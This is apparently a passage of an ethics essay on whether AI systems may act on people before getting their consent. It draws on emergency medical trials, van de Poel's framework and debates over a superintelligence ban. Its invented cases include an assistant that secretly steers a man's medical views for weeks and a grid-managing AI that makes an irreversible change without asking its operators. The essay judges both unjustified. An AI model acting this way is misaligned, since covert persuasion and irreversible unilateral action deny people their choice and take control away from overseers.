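Some people think that even building superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, would be an impermissible imposition without the explicit consent of all humanity. Rost attributes this claim to Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, and to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On this view, nobody may expose other people to a grave risk without asking them, and superintelligence would expose everyone.

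*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) mainly argues that people couldn't control a superintelligence any more than a fern could control General Motors. If humanity lost control, every government would lose control of its own country, so AI companies are taking part in what could amount to the overthrow of governments, even if they don't intend it. Aguirre calls it "deeply wrong" that the discussion has sidelined nearly all of humanity. He could still accept human-level general AI if people kept it under control, many stakeholders agreed on how to govern it, and nobody let it develop into superintelligence. Agreement among many stakeholders would require less than the consent of all humanity.

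Fortune (2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that governments are letting companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth".

The comparison also shows why later approval would be worthless here. If superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to ask, so a company that asked afterward could hear only from people for whom the gamble had turned out well. Those people might be equally delighted whether the risk of extinction had been 1 percent or 50 percent.

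On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control and there is "strong public buy-in". The institute counted more than 15,000 signatures that day, and Rost gives a later figure of over 133,000. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the political strategist Steve Bannon among the signatories.

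"Strong public buy-in" is a form of prior approval, but it requires far less than everyone's consent. The statement doesn't specify which public it means or how much support is enough. Support from 95 percent of people would surely count, but would still leave out 50 million people in every billion. Russell, who signed the statement, describes it as simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures. That description fits the first condition but not the second, public buy-in, because people could reasonably reject a superintelligence that was perfectly safe.

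The institute also released a US poll. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought superintelligence should wait until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and that only 5 percent supported the current unregulated development. Aguirre said no AI developer had been asking humanity whether this was acceptable, and that his institute had. The poll covered only Americans, who are about 4 percent of humanity. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The poll doesn't support that, since someone can dislike the lack of regulation, or have no opinion, without opposing the race.

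### The case for going ahead

Railways, electricity and the internet spread without a world vote. People who hated them had to live with them, and some suffered as a result. If such changes had needed everyone's consent, one person could have stopped them. The same rule would let one person veto a ban on superintelligence, and some people badly want superintelligence.

Supporters of prior consent can reply that building something that might kill people needs their permission, while leaving them alone doesn't. This argument is much more convincing for superintelligence than for railways, which never threatened everyone at once. Governments could also count the accidents on early railways and make rules in response.

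But leaving people alone can also kill them. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children. If the company spent three years arranging a vote on its mosquitoes, about 1.8 million people could die without having been asked about the delay. Bostrom and colleagues make a similar point about superintelligence: it might make human lives vastly longer, so whether people now alive are saved could depend on how soon it arrives. As with tranexamic acid, though, delay causes deaths only if the treatment works, and nobody knows yet whether it does.

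Bostrom and colleagues ask what policymakers, whatever their politics, should care about more than usual if superintelligence is coming. Their list includes fast progress, but also work on safety, the ability to stop a catastrophic race, and a share of the benefits for everyone. They imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She bears her share of the risk whether or not she consents, so fairness requires that she also share in the benefits.

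Those benefits could be enormous. If the world economy grew to 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, 5 percent of it could pay everyone $40,000 a year. Such payments would be a good answer to the complaint that the girl takes risks so that others can get rich. But she still wouldn't have agreed to the risk, and she would receive the money only if things went well.

They also warn that asking first may not be enough. An AI "super-persuader" could talk almost anyone into almost anything, so a person's agreement might count only if she had a capable AI adviser of her own. They want governments to be able either to decide very quickly or to slow AI down until their decisions can keep up. Slowing it down would leave time to ask people.

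A company may say that it can't wait for consent because its rivals won't. Aguirre agrees that no company or country can easily stop alone, and proposes that the United States and China lead an international agreement to limit the computing power used for AI. If they can make such an agreement, humanity may still have time to ask first, even if a company racing its rivals feels that it doesn't.

### People who don't exist yet

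A woman born twenty years after the mosquitoes' release may exist only because it kept her mother from dying of malaria as a child, so it is hard to say what her approval of the release would mean.

Gunderson (2008) discusses a similar problem in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*. Some people oppose inheritable changes to human genes because future generations haven't consented to them. Gunderson thinks this objection is confused, since someone who doesn't exist can neither consent nor fail to. Like Chwang's critics, he doesn't count later approval as consent, so future people, once born, can offer only something like approval or forgiveness.

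Asking what a future person would have wanted doesn't help much either. Doctors can try to respect the values an unconscious patient already has, but someone who will be born in 2100 has none yet. Even an apparent benefit like a better memory could harm someone with painful memories.

Gunderson also cites the philosopher Søren Holm, who points out that people routinely make decisions with huge effects on their descendants, such as which country to live in. If a lack of consent were enough to rule out a genetic change, it would also rule out using one to prevent Tay-Sachs, a devastating inherited disease. So an act isn't wrong just because future people haven't consented to it. For the same reason, an AI company can't claim that their later consent will justify what it does.

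Complaints from people who exist only because of the AI's action are also hard to count. Suppose an AI system forces millions of people to move, and some of them meet in the camps and have children. Those children can't easily say that the move made them worse off, because without it they wouldn't exist. They may even be glad it happened, but people tend to be attached to their own lives, so their gladness is weak evidence that the system acted well. If the company kept holding votes, its approval would probably rise as these children replaced the people who remembered their old homes, and after a century or so nobody who had been moved would be left to vote.

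Gunderson suggests asking whether a change leaves future people able to reason about right and wrong and act on their conclusions, a test that doesn't depend on what those people say. He would favour a genetic change that helped people control violent urges, but not one that deadened their empathy. By this test, the mosquitoes seem harmless. An AI that raised a generation unable to question it would fail, even if that generation was content. Future people can also refuse whatever is still going on, if someone has left them a way to stop it.

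### Could people understand the question?

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines humans who serve ants, as a superintelligent AI might one day serve humans. In one story, the humans have come to enjoy killing anteaters that threaten a colony, so they breed anteaters on huge farms and release them next to the ants to have more to kill. Some ants get eaten. The ants would hate this if they understood it, but nobody could explain an anteater farm to them, even afterward. If the ants could vote on the humans' work, they might well approve, because they would see only humans rushing to defend them.

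Conitzer also considers humans who are allowed to do only what ants can recognise. They may lead an infected ant away from its colony, but they may not make a drug to treat the infection, and many colonies collapse. In another story, a "Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences" tries to decide what ants would want if they understood everything humans do. It concludes that they would like to travel at close to the speed of light. Conitzer isn't sure the council's question has an answer, since an ant that understood physics would be a very different creature. Yudkowsky's proposal has the same problem because it depends on what people would want if they were much wiser.

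Humans may not be as far below AI as ants are below humans. Conitzer considers whether people could still follow an AI's reasoning with a lot of effort and help, and so usefully take part in decisions. He doesn't see how anyone could be confident of that, though he thinks AI could become dangerous long before it was that far ahead.

People also don't need to understand how something works to judge its results. A patient can agree to a malaria drug without knowing any chemistry. Rost describes a similar idea from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who thought people could accept an authority because of its track record, without following its reasoning. But Raz applied this only where people can judge the results for themselves. People could do this in the mosquito case because doctors can count malaria cases and biologists can check what has happened to the birds and fish. If only the AI could detect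 the harm it had done, people would have to vote based on whatever it chose to show them.

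## Which conditions carry over from medicine to AI?

Doctors and researchers may act on people before asking them only if other conditions protect those people. The first nine rows of this table come mostly from the US rule on emergency trials. The last four cover conditions that doctors and researchers can usually take for granted, but that a company using an AI would have to arrange.

| Condition | What it protects in medicine | Could an AI meet it? |
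|---|---|---|
| Grave and urgent danger | People's say over ordinary decisions | Yes, unless its designers created the hurry |
| Inability to ask | Patients who could still refuse | Sometimes, but most users can answer within minutes |
| Benefit to the person acted on | Patients from being used only to gain knowledge | Yes, if the act serves that person and not just the company |
| Evidence gathered beforehand | Patients from untested ideas | Yes for acts it repeats often, hardly ever for a unique one |
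| Independent approval | Patients from researchers' enthusiasm | Yes for a type of act, rarely for a decision made in seconds |
| Advance publicity | The chance to object or opt out | Easily for users, with difficulty for strangers |
| Prompt notice | Patients' control over what happens next | Yes, often at once |
| The right to stop | Patients' control over their own bodies | Yes, unless the act is already complete |
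| Monitoring by outsiders | Later patients, if a treatment does harm | Yes, if the company opens its records |
| The act is reversible | The chance to correct a mistake; doctors often can't, but each treatment affects one patient | Often, if designers choose reversible steps |
| The AI doesn't influence the answer | An honest reply; few treatments change what patients think of research | Hard to guarantee if the person uses the AI every day |
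| Someone else asks the question | Patients' freedom to complain | Yes, if the company pays for it and doesn't control it |
| Refusal has consequences | The point of asking; a patient who refuses can leave the trial | Yes, if the company commits itself beforehand to reversal or compensation |

An AI could meet some of these conditions better than a hospital. In the trial of oestrogen for injured patients, researchers took almost a week on average to tell patients or their families what they had done, but an assistant can tell a user as soon as she can read a message. Publicity would also be cheaper, because a company can message all its users for almost nothing. *Community consultation and public disclosure for the Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice* reports that each hospital spent an average of 139 staff hours and about $18,822 on consulting and informing the public.

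They might not notice, though. In the *Patient and surrogate attitudes via an interviewer-administered survey*, 45 of the 93 people surveyed, about three and a half years after a typical enrolment, didn't remember that they or their relative had been in the trial.

Independent approval is also harder to secure than it looks. In *Justification of Deferral of Consent in the ACT-GLOBAL Adaptive Platform Trial* (Shamy, Singh and colleagues, 2026), the leaders of this international stroke trial gave their reasons for using deferred consent. They judged that the trial met six conditions: there was real uncertainty about the treatments, the trial included standard care, it was rigorous enough to change practice, patients were likely to be unable to consent, asking a surrogate would cause a harmful delay, and the leaders had taken steps to limit the loss of autonomy.

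They may well be right, and publishing the reasons lets other people challenge them. But people who want a trial to go ahead shouldn't be the only ones to judge it. An AI company that answered a similar list about its own system would have the same conflict of interest.

Medicine doesn't always have an outsider ask for consent, either. In *MR CLEAN-NO IV*, another stroke trial with deferred consent, the trial's own trained research staff ask, and a refusal ends the patient's participation immediately. This arrangement is less worrying than an AI asking about its own conduct, because a patient can discuss the decision with relatives and with doctors outside the trial. Someone who gets most of her advice from the AI that acted on her may not think to consult anyone else.

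Whoever asks for consent can influence the answer without lying. In the PAMPer survey, 82 percent of people accepted enrolling patients in the trial without consent. That rose to 85 percent after the interviewer told them that plasma had saved lives, and fell to 72 percent when she asked them to imagine that it hadn't helped. An AI could get a more favorable answer by mentioning its successes first.

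### Van de Poel's sixteen conditions

The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, treats the launch of a new technology as an experiment on society. Nobody can learn all its effects until people use it, and by then it may be hard to remove. He took the requirements of three codes for research on people, including the Nuremberg Code, and adapted them into sixteen conditions, which fall into four groups:

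- **Avoiding harm:** There is no other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits. Someone monitors the technology while protecting privacy, and is able and willing to change or stop it. Those responsible contain the risks as far as they reasonably can, expand use gradually, keep the design flexible so that society doesn't get locked in, and don't weaken society's ability to cope with surprises.
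- **Doing good:** It is reasonable to expect social benefits, and everyone's responsibilities are clear.
- **Respecting choice:** The people affected know about the experiment, can influence it and can withdraw from it. Democratically legitimate bodies approve it.
- **Fairness:** Vulnerable people stay out of the experiment, get extra protection or particularly benefit. Risks and benefits are shared fairly. Harm is reversed or, if that is impossible, compensated.

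Many of van de Poel's conditions match the medical ones, including those on evidence, monitoring, information and the right to leave. The biggest difference is that he doesn't require each person's consent. A company often can't identify everyone a technology might affect, and even if it could, requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto. It may also know too little about the risks to inform anyone properly. He therefore relies on democratic approval. To prevent a majority from simply sacrificing a minority, he adds the fairness conditions and the rights to influence the experiment and withdraw from it.

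He also sets no condition about urgency or whether people could have been asked. Omitting them makes sense for launching a technology, which usually takes months, but would be far too permissive for a single act. A parliament's approval of a health assistant wouldn't entitle the assistant to change a conscious woman's prescription without asking her. An overall benefit to society wouldn't be enough either, since she might be worse off.

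In other ways, van de Poel's list is stricter than the US emergency rule. It includes compensation, which the rule's text on eCFR doesn't mention. He took that condition from the Declaration of Helsinki, an international code for medical research. His condition about expanding gradually matters more for AI than for most medical trials, because a trial enrols patients over months or years, while a software update can reach millions of people in a day.

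A company could use van de Poel's conditions to decide whether to release a system, and the medical conditions to decide what the system may do to a particular person. However, neither list deals with a technology that changes the opinions of the people who judge it. Van de Poel wants people to be able to influence the experiment, but doesn't discuss what to do if it changes their views.

Each of his conditions holds unless there is a stronger moral reason against it. This is sensible, but it gives a determined company plenty of room to argue. Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions*, make the conditions more definite for AI in schools. They recommend gradual testing, from small controlled trials to larger ones in classrooms, for software that only assists a teacher. They would make such testing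 compulsory once a teacher starts handing supervision over to the software, and would also require researchers to ask users about problems instead of waiting for complaints.

### Three invented cases

The following cases are invented.

A man who lives alone is talking to his AI assistant when he stops mid-sentence. The assistant asks twice whether he is all right, hears nothing for half a minute and calls an ambulance. The man has never heard of this feature, although the company has tested and announced it, a health regulator has approved it, and outside doctors review the calls.

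**The secret argument.** A competent man with epilepsy believes that his medicine is poisoning him and plans to stop taking it next month. For three weeks, his AI assistant works evidence against this belief into conversations about other things. Everything it tells him about the medicine is true, but it hides that it is trying to change his mind. He decides to keep taking the medicine, and then the assistant tells him what it did.

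An AI that maintains a country's power grid concludes that a fault will destroy the grid in two days. None of the engineers has noticed anything wrong. The AI replaces the control system in a way that nobody can undo, and then informs the government.

| Condition | Ambulance call | Secret argument | Power grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grave and urgent danger | Probably | Grave, but not urgent | Only if the forecast is right |
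| Inability to ask | Yes | No | No, it could have asked the operators |
| Benefit to those acted on | Yes | Yes | Only if the forecast is right |
| Evidence beforehand | Yes | Yes about the medicine, not about the secrecy | None that others have checked |
| Independent approval | Yes, for the feature | No | No |
| Advance publicity | Yes, though he missed it | No | No |
| Prompt notice | Yes | No, weeks late | Yes, but too late to matter |
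| Right to stop | Yes, once he wakes | Not while it is secret | No |
| Outside monitoring | Yes | No | No |
| Reversible | Mostly | Partly | No |
| No influence on the answer | Probably | No | Doubtful, since people rely on its account |
| Someone else asks | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Refusal has consequences | Yes, the crew leaves and the feature goes off | Very few | Compensation at most |

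The ambulance call is permissible because the man may be dying, he can't answer, and a mistaken call would do him little harm. The call would still have been right if he had died before the crew arrived, or had woken up annoyed. If he had told the assistant never to call an ambulance, the assistant would need a good reason to doubt that he meant a situation like this one.

Google sells a watch that does something similar. It looks for a sudden loss of pulse, checks twice whether the wearer responds, and calls emergency services after 35 seconds without a response. Shah and Sunshine (2025), in *Loss of Pulse Detection on the Google Pixel Watch 3*, report that in the Seattle area 20 percent of people survive a cardiac arrest if somebody witnesses it and 4 percent if nobody does. The watch probably can't close the whole gap, because a bystander can also start resuscitation. Shah, Chen and colleagues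 (2025), in *Automated loss of pulse detection on a commercial smartwatch*, report that it detected about 67 percent of cases in tests that used a tourniquet to imitate cardiac arrest.

The company also had to consider everyone else who might need an ambulance. In two studies of everyday use, the watch made one mistaken call in 21.67 years of combined wear. At that rate, a million people wearing it all year would cause about 46,000 mistaken calls, although an estimate based on a single call could be several times too high or too low. Asking users first prevents many mistaken calls. In one study, the check-in appeared 16 times and users cancelled it 15 times. An AI that skipped the question to save half a minute could send ambulances to many people who were well.

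The secret argument was unjustified mainly because the man was competent and the assistant had three weeks to be open with him. A competent adult has the right to refuse both medicine and a discussion about it, and the assistant hid its purpose so that he couldn't refuse the discussion. An open argument might have made him more stubborn, and seizures can kill, but he still had the right to refuse.

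Using only true evidence makes the case less bad. Once he knows what happened, he can check the evidence himself and may keep his new opinion for good reasons. His thanks still couldn't justify the secrecy, because they depend on an opinion the assistant changed. The assistant could have told him at the start that it thought he was wrong about the medicine and asked whether he wanted to see why.

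Outsiders would also struggle to notice this kind of persuasion, because an assistant talks to one person in private. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) describes a growing mismatch between social media experiments, such as the Zurich one, and existing oversight. The Zurich researchers at least posted their comments in public, where others could later find them.

The power grid case could involve the greatest benefit of the three, since a country without electricity would soon lose its hospitals and water supply. But the AI had two days to warn the operators and the government, who could have brought in other experts or prepared emergency supplies. It should not have acted without consent, because the change was irreversible, nobody had checked the forecast, and there was time to ask.

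Asking the country afterward wouldn't help much either. If the grid keeps running, the AI may have prevented a disaster, or there may never have been a fault. People would see the same thing in both cases, so their approval would depend on whether they believed the AI.

Suppose instead that the AI had ten seconds to act and believed that only the irreversible change could save the grid. If it were right, a rule against acting would lead to many deaths. Whether the rule is still worth having depends largely on how often an AI in that position would be wrong.

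### Could speed, knowledge or a good record make up the difference?

Designers may create the urgency an AI acts under, but some dangers do move faster than people, and a fast system can save someone whom no human could have reached in time. This is a good argument for letting a smartwatch call an ambulance. But speed also makes asking for consent easier, since an AI can message a user and phone three of her relatives within seconds. If nobody answers, it can often take a temporary step, such as holding a payment for an hour instead of cancelling it.

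Outsiders can check the evidence for a medical treatment, but they may not be able to check an AI's forecasts. One reply is that ignoring the AI would waste the knowledge that makes it useful. People trust medicines they don't understand because researchers have measured the results, and an AI could earn similar trust if it recorded its forecasts in advance and let other people score them. Its own confidence wouldn't be enough, since doctors were also confident about giving children fluid boluses before the FEAST trial found that the boluses increased deaths.

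A doctor's mistake usually harms one patient, while many copies of an AI can make the same mistake at once. But an AI that has acted in a million similar cases could have a far better record than any doctor. If outsiders have measured the results, that record is a strong reason to give the AI more freedom in cases of the same kind.

An AI's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether its warnings of rare disasters are correct. Suppose a fault threatens the power grid on one day in 10,000, and an AI detects 99 percent of such faults but raises a false alarm on 1 percent of ordinary days. Over 10,000 days, it would give about one true alarm and 100 false ones. About 99 percent of its alarms would be wrong, even though it was right on 99 percent of days. If it made an irreversible change after each alarm, about 100 of those changes would be unnecessary.

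A better AI might raise only one false alarm in 10,000 days, and then about half of its alarms would be true. But 10,000 days is more than 27 years, so confirming that rate on a real grid would take decades. Tests on simulated grids would be quicker, but they would cover only the faults that somebody thought to simulate.

An AI that understood how it influences people could try to correct for that influence when it asks what they think. But the AI benefits from a favourable answer, so people would need an independent interviewer, or a comparison with people it hadn't influenced, to find out whether the correction worked.

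### Agreeing in advance

Google's watch avoids most of these difficulties because its owner decides beforehand. According to Google, she has to turn the pulse feature on, can cancel a call during the countdown, and can turn the feature off at any time. *How your Pixel Watch steps in if you stop breathing* (Rudrapatna and Gadh, 2026) describes a newer feature for breathing emergencies that is also opt-in. The man in the invented ambulance case could have had the same choice if the assistant had asked him during setup.

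Some stroke researchers want to give patients this kind of choice too. A stroke can leave someone unable to consent, and asking a surrogate delays a trial's treatment by 20 to 30 minutes. Seeger, Udoh and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Model of Advance Consent for Participation in Acute Stroke Trials*, therefore ask people at risk of a stroke while they are well. The researchers ask about particular trials, because Canadian guidelines don't allow general consent to future research. They ask about no more than two at a time, because stroke patients in focus groups worried about having to consider too many. Consent lasts a year, staff confirm it with patients after six months, and patients can withdraw at any time. If a patient then has a stroke, her relatives can't overrule her, but they can report that she had changed her mind.

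Advance consent is hard to put into practice. Udoh, Dewar and Dowlatshahi tried it at The Ottawa Hospital, where 96 percent of the 157 patients who completed a questionnaire approved of the idea. The researchers then invited 110 people to consent, and 48 did. Three participants had strokes during the following year, but none of them was among the 48, so advance consent brought nobody into a trial.

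An AI company could avoid the problem with numbers by asking every user during setup, including the many who will never need help. But they may agree without reading. The Canadian researchers allowed 10 to 20 minutes to discuss the trials with each patient, while someone setting up a new phone may spend two seconds on each screen. Seeger and colleagues' safeguards would help here too. A company could ask about one kind of act at a time, let each permission expire after a year, and remind people that they can change their minds.

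Letting people opt out is weaker than asking them to agree, since it counts everyone who never heard of the choice as willing. It can also fail people who refuse. The UAB Center for Injury Science in Alabama offers a bracelet to anyone who doesn't want to be in its emergency trials, but warns that they might be enrolled anyway, for instance if they reach the emergency department without it. If they are enrolled, the center destroys their data. Software could do better because it can check a list of refusals before every act.

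Advance permission has clear advantages over consent sought later because people can still prevent the act, don't yet know how it will turn out, and haven't been changed by it. An AI might still talk someone into giving permission, so a company should ask for it in plain, fixed wording before the AI has got to know that person.

Even the man with epilepsy could consent in advance to something like the secret argument. While he still trusts his medicine, he could ask his assistant to talk him out of stopping it if he later wants to, without telling him each time it tries. He would then have agreed to be misled in a particular way, as volunteers for some deceptive experiments do. If he later told the assistant to drop the subject while he was still competent, it would have to comply.

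Nobody can collect that kind of permission from everyone who uses a power grid. A parliament or regulator could decide in advance which emergency steps an AI may take, limit them to steps that engineers can reverse, and make somebody responsible for compensating people if the AI is wrong. This would be the kind of democratic approval van de Poel recommends. Such approval wouldn't cover a disaster that only the AI had thought of. In that case, the AI would have to warn people and try to convince them.
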